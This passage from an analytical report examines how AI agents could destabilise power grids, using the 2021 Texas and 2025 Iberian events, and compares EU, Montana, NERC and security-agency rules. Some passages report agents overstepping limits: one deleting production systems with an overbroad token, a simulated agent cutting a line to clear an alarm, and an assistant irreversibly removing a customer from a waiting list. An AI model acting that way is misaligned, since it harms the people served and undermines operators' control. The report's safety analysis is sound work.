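| 1:51 | Timers start on many generators' relays | below 59.4 |
| 1:54 | Lowest point | 59.304 |
| 1:55 | ERCOT orders another 3,500 MW; the timers stop | 59.401 |
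| 2:00 | It orders another 2,000 MW, for a total of 10,500 MW | rising |
| 2:02 | Frequency is back to normal | above 60 |

The frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes, the relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation. Magness presented ERCOT's preliminary data to its board nine days later in *Review of February 2021 Extreme Cold Weather Event* (2021). *Texas power system was less than 5 minutes from collapse* (Community Impact, 2021) puts the remaining time at about 4 minutes and 37 seconds, which matches the investigators' figure.

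The 17,000 MW was about 28% of the power that Texas was generating at the lowest point. ERCOT's rules reserve at least 25% of demand for automatic load shedding, or about 15,400 MW at that moment. The loss could therefore have exceeded what the automatic scheme was sure to cover, even if every relay had worked. FERC and NERC say only that the loss could "potentially" have caused a complete blackout, and their caution is justified because some of the cuts ERCOT had already ordered were still taking effect.

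Automatic load shedding did almost nothing that night because it starts at 59.3 hertz, while the generators' timers start at 59.4. The frequency stayed between those two levels for more than four minutes. At its lowest, it was 0.004 hertz above the level at which relays would have cut 5% of demand, though a few relays acted anyway and cut 276 MW. Grids normally disconnect customers at a higher frequency than generators, and the investigators recommended a review of the Texas settings.

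So people had to save the grid, and they did it in less time than FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio took to notice a problem. The Texas operators had working frequency readings and little to diagnose, since low frequency means too little generation whatever the reason. The companies that ran the local lines could also cut large amounts of demand within minutes, which FirstEnergy could not do.

The frequency swing caused further losses. Thirteen generating units, which had been producing 3,959 MW, shut down because the frequency was low or changing quickly, well before any nine-minute timer ran out. One was a 933 MW coal unit that shut down as the frequency began to rise. Its turbine valves closed in response, the boiler could not shed heat fast enough, and the pressure exceeded the limit. An AI agent trying to restore the frequency as fast as possible could cause more shutdowns like this one.

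An agent might also misjudge how quickly the next failure would lower the grid's frequency. The investigators calculated how quickly the frequency fell for each 100 MW of lost generation. Between 1:18 and 1:20 a.m., this rate rose by about two-thirds because the remaining generators had less and less spare capacity. The exact increase is uncertain because the calculation uses two small failures, but an agent trained on ordinary days would have expected the frequency to fall more slowly.

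### How load shedding cut off the gas

The cuts grew to 20,000 MW by that evening and continued for nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for up to four days in freezing weather. At least 210 people died during the cold spell, most from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

ERCOT had meant to rotate the outages so that nobody stayed without power for long. But local companies had to spare hospitals, other critical customers, and the circuits reserved for automatic load shedding. Most of the reduction had to come from the remaining circuits, which were too few to rotate the outages among. Load shedding kept the grid running but did terrible harm to the people it disconnected.

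Load shedding also made the fuel shortage worse. Natural gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell by more than half, mainly because wells and processing plants froze or their owners shut them down to prevent freezing. But gas companies mostly cannot produce, process or transport gas without electricity, according to a later study quoted in EUCI's *Coordination of Texas electric and natural gas sectors key*. Most of the gas facilities the investigators surveyed were missing from the lists of protected customers, so load shedding cut the power to some of them. Gas-fired power stations then received less fuel and produced less electricity, which increased the need for load shedding.

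FERC and NERC could not measure this feedback, because ice and wind were also bringing down power lines to the same facilities. It was probably smaller than the direct effect of freezing. Across Texas and the neighbouring regions they studied, freezing caused 44% of the failures and output reductions at generating units, and gas supply problems of all kinds caused 27%.

During a power shortage, it matters which customers are cut off. In a hypothetical case, a compressor station draws 10 MW and supplies gas to power stations that produce 500 MW. Cutting its power reduces demand by 10 MW at first, but removes 500 MW of supply once the gas in the pipeline runs low. An agent that ranks circuits by the megawatts each cut saves would treat the compressor station like 10 MW of houses. To tell them apart, it would need to know what each customer supplies, and in 2021 nobody had that information for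 all of Texas. The state adopted a map of its critical gas and electric infrastructure in April 2022, according to FERC and NERC's progress report *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2022).

### Starting a grid from nothing

If the whole Texas grid had lost power, ERCOT would have needed a black start, a restart using generators that need no outside power. Most large power stations need electricity for pumps, fans and controls before they can produce any. Operators therefore first start a few generators that can start on their own, and use them to power a line to the next station. They repeat this until several separate sections of the grid are running, then connect them.

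They also have to reconnect customers as they go, because generators need something to supply. Texas Public Radio's *If The Texas Power Grid Had Gone Down* (2021) explains that the system can collapse again if supply and demand drift too far apart. This is much more likely on a small island than on a full grid. Suppose an island has one generator rated at 200 megavolt-amperes, with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, and operators connect a neighbourhood that normally draws 10 MW. By the formula used for the 2,000 sites, the frequency initially falls at 0.375 hertz per second. But after a long outage, every heater and refrigerator starts at once, and the neighbourhood may draw 20 MW. The frequency then falls at 0.75 hertz per second, and if the generator responds slowly, it takes less than a second to drop from 60 to 59.3 hertz. On the full Texas grid, even with the lowest inertia investigators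 found during the cold spell, the same 20 MW would lower the frequency by only about 0.002 hertz per second.

ERCOT had 28 black-start units with a total capacity of 1,711 MW, all fueled mainly by natural gas. At the most dangerous moment on 15 February, six were fully or partly unavailable, which removed 14% of the capacity. Over the whole cold spell, 82% of the units at some point failed, ran at reduced output or did not start. These problems did not all happen at once, but a grid restart lasting several days would have depended on units that kept dropping out.

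FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) found that ERCOT had used simulations to check that it had enough blackstart units. The study identified their reliance on one fuel as a greater concern. It recommended that the gas and electricity industries write a joint restart plan, store gas for restarts, and test units that have a backup fuel by running them entirely on it. These recommendations are not mandatory. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) extended the inquiry to the two larger American grids.

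Estimates of how long a black start would take in Texas vary widely. ERCOT's *Black Start* (2025) says restoring the whole region could take "multiple days to weeks". After the emergency, Magness told ERCOT's board that it could take weeks or longer, and The Texas Tribune (2021) reports his warning that blackouts could have occurred for months. These estimates are judgements, and Magness had good reason to stress the danger when he was defending the cuts.

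### The restart of Spain and Portugal

In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 p.m. Portugal reconnected to the continental grid at 6:36 p.m. through a line from Spain, and fully restored its own grid at 12:22 a.m., just under 12 hours after the collapse. Spain's transmission grid was fully restored at about 4 a.m., after about 15 and a half hours.

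The operators started power stations inside Spain and built electrical islands around them, while also bringing in electricity from France and Morocco. The imported electricity turned out to be essential in many places. According to Power Magazine, attempts to restart from local power stations failed in Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalucía, and operators had to energise those areas from neighbouring zones.

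Some black-start units were hard to start. Solar and wind plants that the operators could not control disturbed the balance of the small islands. Telephone and radio systems failed at power stations and local distribution companies, although the transmission operators' systems kept working. The expert panel recommended realistic black-start tests every three years, clear rules for when solar plants may reconnect, and at least 24 hours of voice communication that does not depend on public networks.

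An agent that switches on a whole fleet of solar plants when the voltage returns could cause a sudden imbalance, as data centres can when they reconnect all at once. On an island with one 200-megavolt-ampere generator, 20 MW of unexpected solar power is as disruptive as 20 MW of unexpected demand. During a restart, the agent should therefore have no access to a site until the grid operator releases that site.

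If its grid had collapsed in February 2021, Texas would have been much worse off than Spain, where the weather was mild. Its links to other grids could have carried at most 1,220 MW, less than 2% of demand that evening, and one neighbour was itself short of power. Its black-start units were freezing or short of gas, and the gas industry needed electricity to deliver more. ERCOT's range of days to weeks therefore seems credible. An outage lasting months would be hard to explain unless important equipment had also been damaged.

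### Why relays accept an outage

The Texas Tribune's story, reprinted by Brownwood News, describes the worst case as equipment catching fire and substations blowing up. Relays exist largely to prevent this. A turbine that runs too slowly for too long can suffer harmful vibration and heat, so relays in Texas disconnect it after nine minutes at 59.4 hertz. Customers lose power, but operators still have an intact turbine to restart.

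This is usually a good trade, because outages are short compared with repairs. Suppose a country that uses 30,000 MW goes completely dark for 16 hours. It goes without

30,000 × 16 = 480,000 megawatt-hours

A town that uses 100 MW would lose the same amount of energy if broken equipment cut off its power for 200 days. In practice, the utility would bring in mobile generators or build a temporary line long before then, but it could not do this for fifty towns at once.

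Large transformers are the usual example of hard-to-replace equipment. Manufacturers build them to order, often to a design that fits only one site, and moving one can require special rail cars or trucks. In 2025 and 2026, buyers commonly waited roughly two to four years for a new one. Under the N-1 rule, losing a single transformer should not leave anyone without power for long, and utilities keep some spares. Losing several in the same area can cause a long outage if the spares run out and there is no other route for the power.

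### The Aurora test

In March 2007, researchers at the US Department of Energy's Idaho laboratory deliberately destroyed a large generator in an experiment called Aurora. CNN (2007) obtained a video of the machine shaking and smoking. Some experts told CNN that coordinated attacks could cause widespread damage that might take months to repair.

According to Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020), the researchers wrecked the 27-ton generator with switching commands alone, using no malicious software. Security software that searches for malicious code would therefore not have protected the machine, nor would a rule limiting an AI agent to the normal controls.

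Aurora was a single test on one machine by people who were trying to break it. It showed that such damage is possible, but not how often an agent might cause it by accident. When an agent sends ordinary commands, relays and interlocks would normally block the dangerous ones. The risk is greatest if the agent can also change the protection settings, for example because its owner wants fewer unnecessary disconnections. Reducing them would be a sensible task to give an agent after the blackout in Spain, where overvoltage relays had acted too early. But if the agent makes the relays too tolerant, it reduces short outages at the risk of breaking a generator.

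Protection can also fail to preserve equipment simply because a relay covers only the damage its designers anticipated. A frequency relay on a turbine does not protect the water pipes that burst when a city has no heating.

### When the outage itself does the damage

For some customers, a power outage itself causes lasting damage. An aluminium smelter passes a very large current through molten salt, and this current also keeps the salt at about 960°C. After several hours without power, the salt and metal begin to solidify in the cells. Workers may then have to clear or rebuild the cells one by one, which can take months. The Spanish restart was fast, but it would still have been too slow for a smelter that was reconnected last.

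A smelter can tolerate a short interruption, and it uses so much electricity that it is attractive to disconnect in an emergency. An agent might learn from several one-hour cuts that disconnecting the smelter costs little. But the cost stays low only for the first few hours, then jumps to that of rebuilding part of a factory. A load-shedding plan should therefore set a reconnection deadline for every such customer, and an agent should disconnect one only if it is sure it can meet the deadline.

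The Texan chemical industry also suffered lasting damage in 2021. The state has nearly three-quarters of America's capacity for basic chemicals, and as much as 80% of that was offline after the storm. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, whom FERC and NERC cite, compared the effect on refining and chemicals to that of a hurricane and expected supply chains to be disrupted until the end of the year. Some of this was due to the cold itself rather than the power outages.

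### What $100 billion of damage would take

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates that an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far.

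The estimate implies a cost per person per day:

$100 billion / (100 million × 7) ≈ $143

This fits the North American blackout of 2003 fairly well. If 50 million people had lost power for one day, the cost would have been about $7 billion, and estimates of the U.S. cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

The formula does not fit Texas. Even if all 4.5 million people had been without power for the full four days, it would give losses of $2.6 billion. The Dallas analysts put the losses from the outages at $80–130 billion, at least 30 times as much. The cold itself probably caused some of those losses, but a blackout in a deep freeze also bursts pipes, stops factories and kills people. An accident at the wrong time of year could therefore cause $100 billion in losses while affecting far fewer than 100 million people.

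Accidental blackouts have come much closer than attacks to the scale of GovAI's scenario, in which 100 million people lose power for a week. That is 700 million person-days without power. The Iberian blackout affected 50 million people for at most 16 hours, or no more than 33 million person-days. GovAI's scenario is therefore at least 21 times as large as the Iberian blackout, but thousands of times larger than the worst attack.

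GovAI finds that the main obstacle for attackers is coordinating different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. An infrastructure owner's AI agent may not face this obstacle. If it already has write access to hundreds of sites, one mistaken plan can reach them all, as one faulty CrowdStrike file reached 8.5 million computers.

However, the attackers in the report also try to keep the grid down after it collapses. After an accident, operators can disconnect the agent, and everyone with access to the grid is trying to restore it. This makes an accidental week-long outage much less likely than the number of affected sites would suggest. It would require either widespread equipment damage or a restart that keeps failing. Texas had the conditions for repeated restart failures in February 2021, even though no transformers were broken.

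## Laws and guidance on AI that operates critical infrastructure

Few binding rules specifically address AI that runs infrastructure. The European Union has a detailed law, but its requirements for infrastructure start in December 2027 and probably won't cover most agents whose goal is to cut costs. In the United States, Montana has a short statute on the subject, and federal grid standards apply to utilities regardless of what software they use. The most specific advice comes from security agencies and is voluntary.

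### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, managing road traffic, or supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. Recital 55, part of the Act's preamble, explains that these systems are high-risk because a failure could endanger life and health on a large scale and noticeably disrupt social and economic activity.

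Most of the difficulty comes from the term "safety component", which the Act as adopted in 2024 defines as a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The first part of the definition describes devices such as alarms and interlocks, but the second could cover almost any controller with write access to a power grid.

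Recital 55 more narrowly describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people, but that the infrastructure does not need to function. A fire alarm in a data centre meets both conditions, since the computers run without it, but an agent that schedules power stations may meet neither.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the high-risk category narrowly. An infrastructure system counts only if it performs one of six safety functions: detecting dangerous situations, detecting the need for safety-relevant maintenance, preventing physical harm, limiting it, reducing its consequences, or supervising another system that does one of these things. The draft excludes systems that only inform, support, organise or optimise.

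It also limits the rule to companies that a member state has formally identified as critical entities under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at one utility and unregulated by this part of the Act at a smaller one. Point 2 does not cover safety components in the nuclear part of a nuclear power station, because other EU law and treaties do.

### An agent with no safety role

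Suppose a grid operator gives an agent write access to line switches and generator settings solely to lower costs, while relays and human operators still provide the safety protection. The draft has no electricity example in which an AI system operates grid equipment, but several examples come close to the boundary.

| Example in the draft | High-risk? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors road traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes | Directly affects road safety |
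| Analyses traffic flow but triggers no changes | No | Only provides insights |
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | Concerns critical functions |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check | No | Only enriches the operator's decision |
| Forecasts demand to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
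| Forecasts grid imbalances, which also influences market traders | No | No direct link to harm |

The two traffic examples suggest that an AI that acts is more likely to count than one that only analyses. By that logic an agent that opens power lines could be covered. But the draft's general rule excludes optimisation unless the system itself protects something, and this agent protects nothing. On the draft as it stands, the agent is probably not high-risk. (The two anomaly detectors are so alike that a supplier could have trouble telling which one it sells.)

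In the last row, the European Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead traders, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it still leaves the system out because the link to harm is indirect. In the three-line corridor, the agent that bought 30 MW of distant power also caused harm only indirectly, because relays disconnected the lines. Requiring a direct link suits a fire alarm, but it suits cascades poorly because nearly all the damage happens several steps away from the first action.

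The draft also treats loss of service differently from physical damage. It describes a traffic analysis system as one that may affect the availability of services without being responsible for harmful outcomes. Cloud computing and domain name services are on the list of critical digital infrastructure, but an agent doing the job of AWS's Enactors would probably still not be covered, because deleting an address doesn't damage equipment. This distinction is harder to apply to electricity, since the loss of service in Texas in 2021 contributed to many deaths.

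When deciding whether a system is a safety component, a company should also consider whether a redundant system could prevent the harm. This rewards owners who install a good interlock. However, the agent that raised the tank's target level made the tank's safeguard act 91 times a year instead of once. If the safeguard keeps such an agent out of the high-risk category, the Act does not require anyone to count how often the safeguard acts.

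Classification also depends on the intended purpose, as the supplier defines it. If a supplier tells its agent to cut costs and keep every line within its limits, the agent has something like a safety function. An agent told only to cut costs does not, so its supplier has a lighter legal burden even though the agent is more dangerous.

The draft treats several linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a company cannot avoid the high-risk rules by dividing the work among them. A company also cannot avoid the rules just by having a person approve each action.

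Lawyers disagree about how broad the high-risk category is. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft, calls it a "narrow gateway" and stresses that cost optimisers fall outside it. *The EU AI Act*, a Mondaq article for energy executives, warns that many systems already used in power generation and grid operations may be high-risk.

The second half of the Act's definition gives the broader view some support. A court could find that an agent endangers health if its malfunction cuts power to a city in freezing weather, whatever its supplier intended. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* still expects market surveillance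 authorities to start from the guidelines, so a company that departs from them will need to document its reasons. The same article reports that the consultation ran until 23 July 2026 and that the final version was due by the end of the year.

### What high-risk status would require

Three articles of the Act matter most for a system that does qualify.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life. The supplier must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, then reduce them and test the result. For a grid agent, doing this seriously would include checking whether the grid still meets the N-1 rule after each kind of action. But the supplier may know little about the grid around a customer's equipment, and in Spain even the grid operator lacked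 data on private relays.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The last requirement is hard to meet if taken literally, because stopping an agent does not reconnect a line it has switched off. The article sets no response time, so it leaves open whether people can act within the intervention window.

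Article 15 requires a system to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. It must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. Of the three articles' requirements, this one comes closest to addressing the problem of two agents that are each right about their own data. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as a way to achieve robustness, but does not prescribe a separate interlock.

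Suppliers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance, with no outside inspector. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus Regulation, moved the date to 2 December 2027. McCann FitzGerald adds that systems already in use on that date are exempt until their design changes significantly, except those used by public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

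A utility that installs an agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for years outside these rules. That would depend largely on whether replacing the agent's language model counts as a significant change of design. Suppliers replace these models every few months, and a new model can behave differently on the same grid with the same permissions.

### What Montana took out of its bill

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mainly protects the right to own and use computers. State and local authorities may restrict lawful computing only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. One section covers critical infrastructure that an AI system controls "in whole or in part".

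The bill that the Montana Legislature first considered was much stricter about critical infrastructure operated by AI. It would have required facility operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to annually review and test a plan for running the facility without the AI, and to consider what disruption a full shutdown might cause.

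Montana legislators removed the shutdown duty before the bill passed, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The governor signed the final version on 16 April 2025 (Montana Free Press, *2025 Capitol Tracker*, 2025). The codified law, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025), still requires developing a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework.

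The operator writes this policy after deploying the system. The Act does not require the operator to test the policy or show it to anyone, and it sets no deadline or penalty. A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance. One of the frameworks the Act names, "ISO/IEC 4200", is apparently a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

The Act also leaves unclear which systems the duty covers. The AI has to make, or be a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the Act does not define. Colorado's 2024 AI law, which has a very similar list of exceptions, uses the term for decisions about individual people, such as whether they get a job or a loan. If a Montana court adopted that meaning, opening a breaker that supplies a whole town would not count as a consequential decision.

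Even under a broader reading, the exceptions exclude some relevant systems. One covers tools that give recommendations in natural language under an acceptable use policy, which could include a control-room assistant. Another covers "networking" technologies, so an agent that configures routers might be exempt.

### American grid standards

The U.S. rules with the most force, the grid reliability standards, apply whether or not a utility uses AI. Compliance was largely voluntary in 2003, but after that year's North American blackout, Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005. NERC writes them, FERC approves them, and utilities that break them can face large fines.

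Some of these standards address specific failures in Ohio. Transmission operators must assess the state of their grid at least every 30 minutes, have a monitor that alerts staff when the alarm system stops working, and fill their real-time positions with NERC-certified people. A utility could let an agent carry out switching, as it already lets conventional software adjust power stations, but certified people would still have to be on duty and be responsible for the result.

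A separate group of cybersecurity standards requires utilities to restrict who can reach important control systems and to record how those systems are configured. For the most important control centres, utilities must also test certain changes outside the live system first. These rules would have made several of the mistakes at PocketOS less likely, such as leaving a powerful login in an unrelated file.

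The cybersecurity standards mostly assume that the danger comes from intruders. They define a security incident as a malicious act or suspicious event, which doesn't cover an agent that uses its own login to switch off the wrong line. If many customers lose power, the utility has to report the outage under a different standard. If the grid keeps running with no safety margin left and nobody notices, the utility may not have to report anything.

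The standards also bind only companies that NERC has registered, mainly those that own or operate large parts of the high-voltage grid. The company in the earlier scenario, with batteries and cold stores at 2,000 small sites, would probably not be registered. FERC's order of July 2026 began to bring large data centres under mandatory rules, but it treated them as customers of the grid and did not address what an AI agent may do in a control room.

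### Advice from the security agencies

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists a higher risk of cascading failure, caused by tighter coupling of actions, among the possible effects of unreliable AI in industrial plants. CISA wrote the guidance with the NSA, the FBI and one agency each from Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand.

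The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such environments. They advise owners to limit active control by AI unless a person is involved, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also want owners to ask first whether an established technology would do the job.

Much of the advice is about limiting AI's direct access to equipment. Plants should send data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back in. If the AI fails or its results fall below a set standard, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should test the system away from live equipment, first without real hardware and then with it, before they try it in production. Logs should show which commands came from an AI, which would help operators who have to work out what happened while the agent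 is still acting.

The guidance also addresses Bainbridge's concern about lost skills. Owners should keep staff in practice at running the plant by hand and teach them to check the AI against other evidence, such as a second sensor. Contracts with suppliers should let the owner decide when to disable an AI feature.

All of this advice assumes that language models are used mostly on business networks. The agencies use the Purdue model, which ranks industrial systems from sensors and valves at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5, and they place typical language-model uses at the top two levels. Haufe's example of an agent that changes planning records shows that keeping a model at those levels gives little protection if staff at lower levels act on information from the business network.

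Six agencies followed on 1 May 2026 with guidance on AI agents in general, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* lists two agencies from the United States and one each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance sorts the risks into five groups, and the earlier cases include an example of each.

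| Risk group | A matching case |
|---|---|
| Privilege | The PocketOS agent used a token that covered the whole hosting account |
| Design and configuration | Kiro ran with a role broader than its owners expected |
| Behaviour | The simulated agent switched off the direct line because this cleared the alarm most cheaply |
| Structural | Two agents in the three-line corridor acted on each other's outdated data |
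| Accountability | Amazon and its critics disagreed about whether a person or an agent had made the mistake |

The agencies want organisations to introduce agents step by step and, according to a summary by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), limit them to low-risk tasks. TechInformed reports that they also call for human approval of high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. That rule would have stopped both deletions of production systems. It would work less well on a grid, where it is harder to judge in advance which actions are reversible.

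According to the conclusion, which ASIS International (an association of security professionals) quotes at length, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. Until standards and testing methods mature, they should prioritise "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains". This conflicts with the usual reason for buying an agent, which is efficiency. A grid operator that followed this advice would leave the spare 30 MW on each line unused, even though using it would save money every day.

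The Australian agency repeated its warning in August 2026 after a minor incident. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), a user asked an AI assistant only for a place in a gym class. The assistant booked classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal.

Both sets of guidance are voluntary. CISA and its partners write that their principles impose no requirements and override no existing legal duties. A regulator, insurer or court might still use them to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

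### Five protections compared

The earlier cases point to five protections that would have prevented or limited damage. The instruments cover them unevenly.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | Montana | NERC standards, registered companies only | Guidance of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | Security against outsiders; no cap on what the owner may grant | Left to the owner's policy | Binding for important control systems | Strict privileges; no permanent connection into the plant |
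| Independent interlocks | Fail-safe plans are one option | Left to the owner's policy | Binding rules on relays and other protection, whatever the controller | Safe operating limits and fail-safe mechanisms |
| Staged change | Testing before use | Left to the owner's policy | Testing of certain changes at the most important centres | Test systems first, then low-risk tasks |
| Ability to run by hand | People must be able to override and stop the AI | Removed from the bill | Certified staff, backup control centres and restart plans | Return to manual control or conventional automation |
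| Incident reporting | Binding for serious incidents | None | Binding for large outages and security incidents | Response plans and voluntary sharing |
| Legal force | Binding from December 2027 | Binding, with no stated penalty | Binding, with fines | None |

The EU's AI Act might not require a supplier to report a large blackout that harmed nobody. Under the Act, a disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident, which the supplier must report within two days, only if it is both serious and irreversible. The Iberian blackout, for example, was reversed within a day. A blackout that caused deaths, serious injuries or serious damage to property would still have to be reported.

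Another European law, the NIS2 directive on network security, fills part of this gap by requiring essential companies to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. The directive covers disruptions of service as well as attacks, so it could apply to a utility or cloud provider whose agent deleted something important. Authorities would then learn of the failure, but not necessarily of the agent's part in it.

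None of the AI-specific laws or guidance requires a hard interlock, the strongest of the five protections. That requirement comes from older safety rules, such as those for nuclear plants. US rules for plants with dangerous chemicals also require companies to assess the safety effects of changes in technology or procedures before making them. Connecting an AI agent to the controls would very likely count as such a change, but raising a tank's target level from 9.30 to 9.45 m³, within limits that engineers have already approved, might not.

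### Whether existing rules are enough

A utility could reasonably argue that it needs no special law on AI. The N-1 rule applies whether a person, a script or an agent opened the line. If the grid no longer meets the rule, the utility is in breach and has to fix the problem. A rule about results also stays useful longer than one about a technology, since a law written for the chatbots of 2023 would not have covered most of what agents do in 2026. A special law can also do harm if it makes a company avoid useful automation, such as the fast voltage control that Spain lacked.

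Existing rules mostly govern equipment, staff and security, and barely cover how an agent makes decisions. A utility can prove that a relay has the right setting and that an operator has passed an exam, but no comparable test shows that an agent will leave a safety margin alone when using it would be advantageous. CISA and its partners write that international technical standards for AI mainly suit office systems rather than industrial ones, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of infrastructure.

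The utility's argument is strongest for its own control room, where one company is responsible for the whole grid in its area and a regulator can fine it. Even there, timing is a weakness, because the standards require an assessment only every half hour and an agent that acts once a minute can take 30 actions in between. Each action could look harmless, yet the grid could spend most of that half hour one failure away from a cascade. A regulator could address this without mentioning AI by requiring a new security check before any automatic controller takes its next significant action.

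The argument is much weaker outside the control room. Price-driven batteries, private solar plants and data centres can change supply or demand by thousands of megawatts, and many of their owners have no duty to keep the wider grid secure. For these companies, regulating the effect on the grid may matter more than classifying the software as high-risk. A ramp limit, which restricts how quickly equipment can change its output or consumption, would apply equally to an AI agent and a simple script. Several owners could still react to the same price at once, so the grid operator would also need to know how their equipment responds and have the authority to slow it down.
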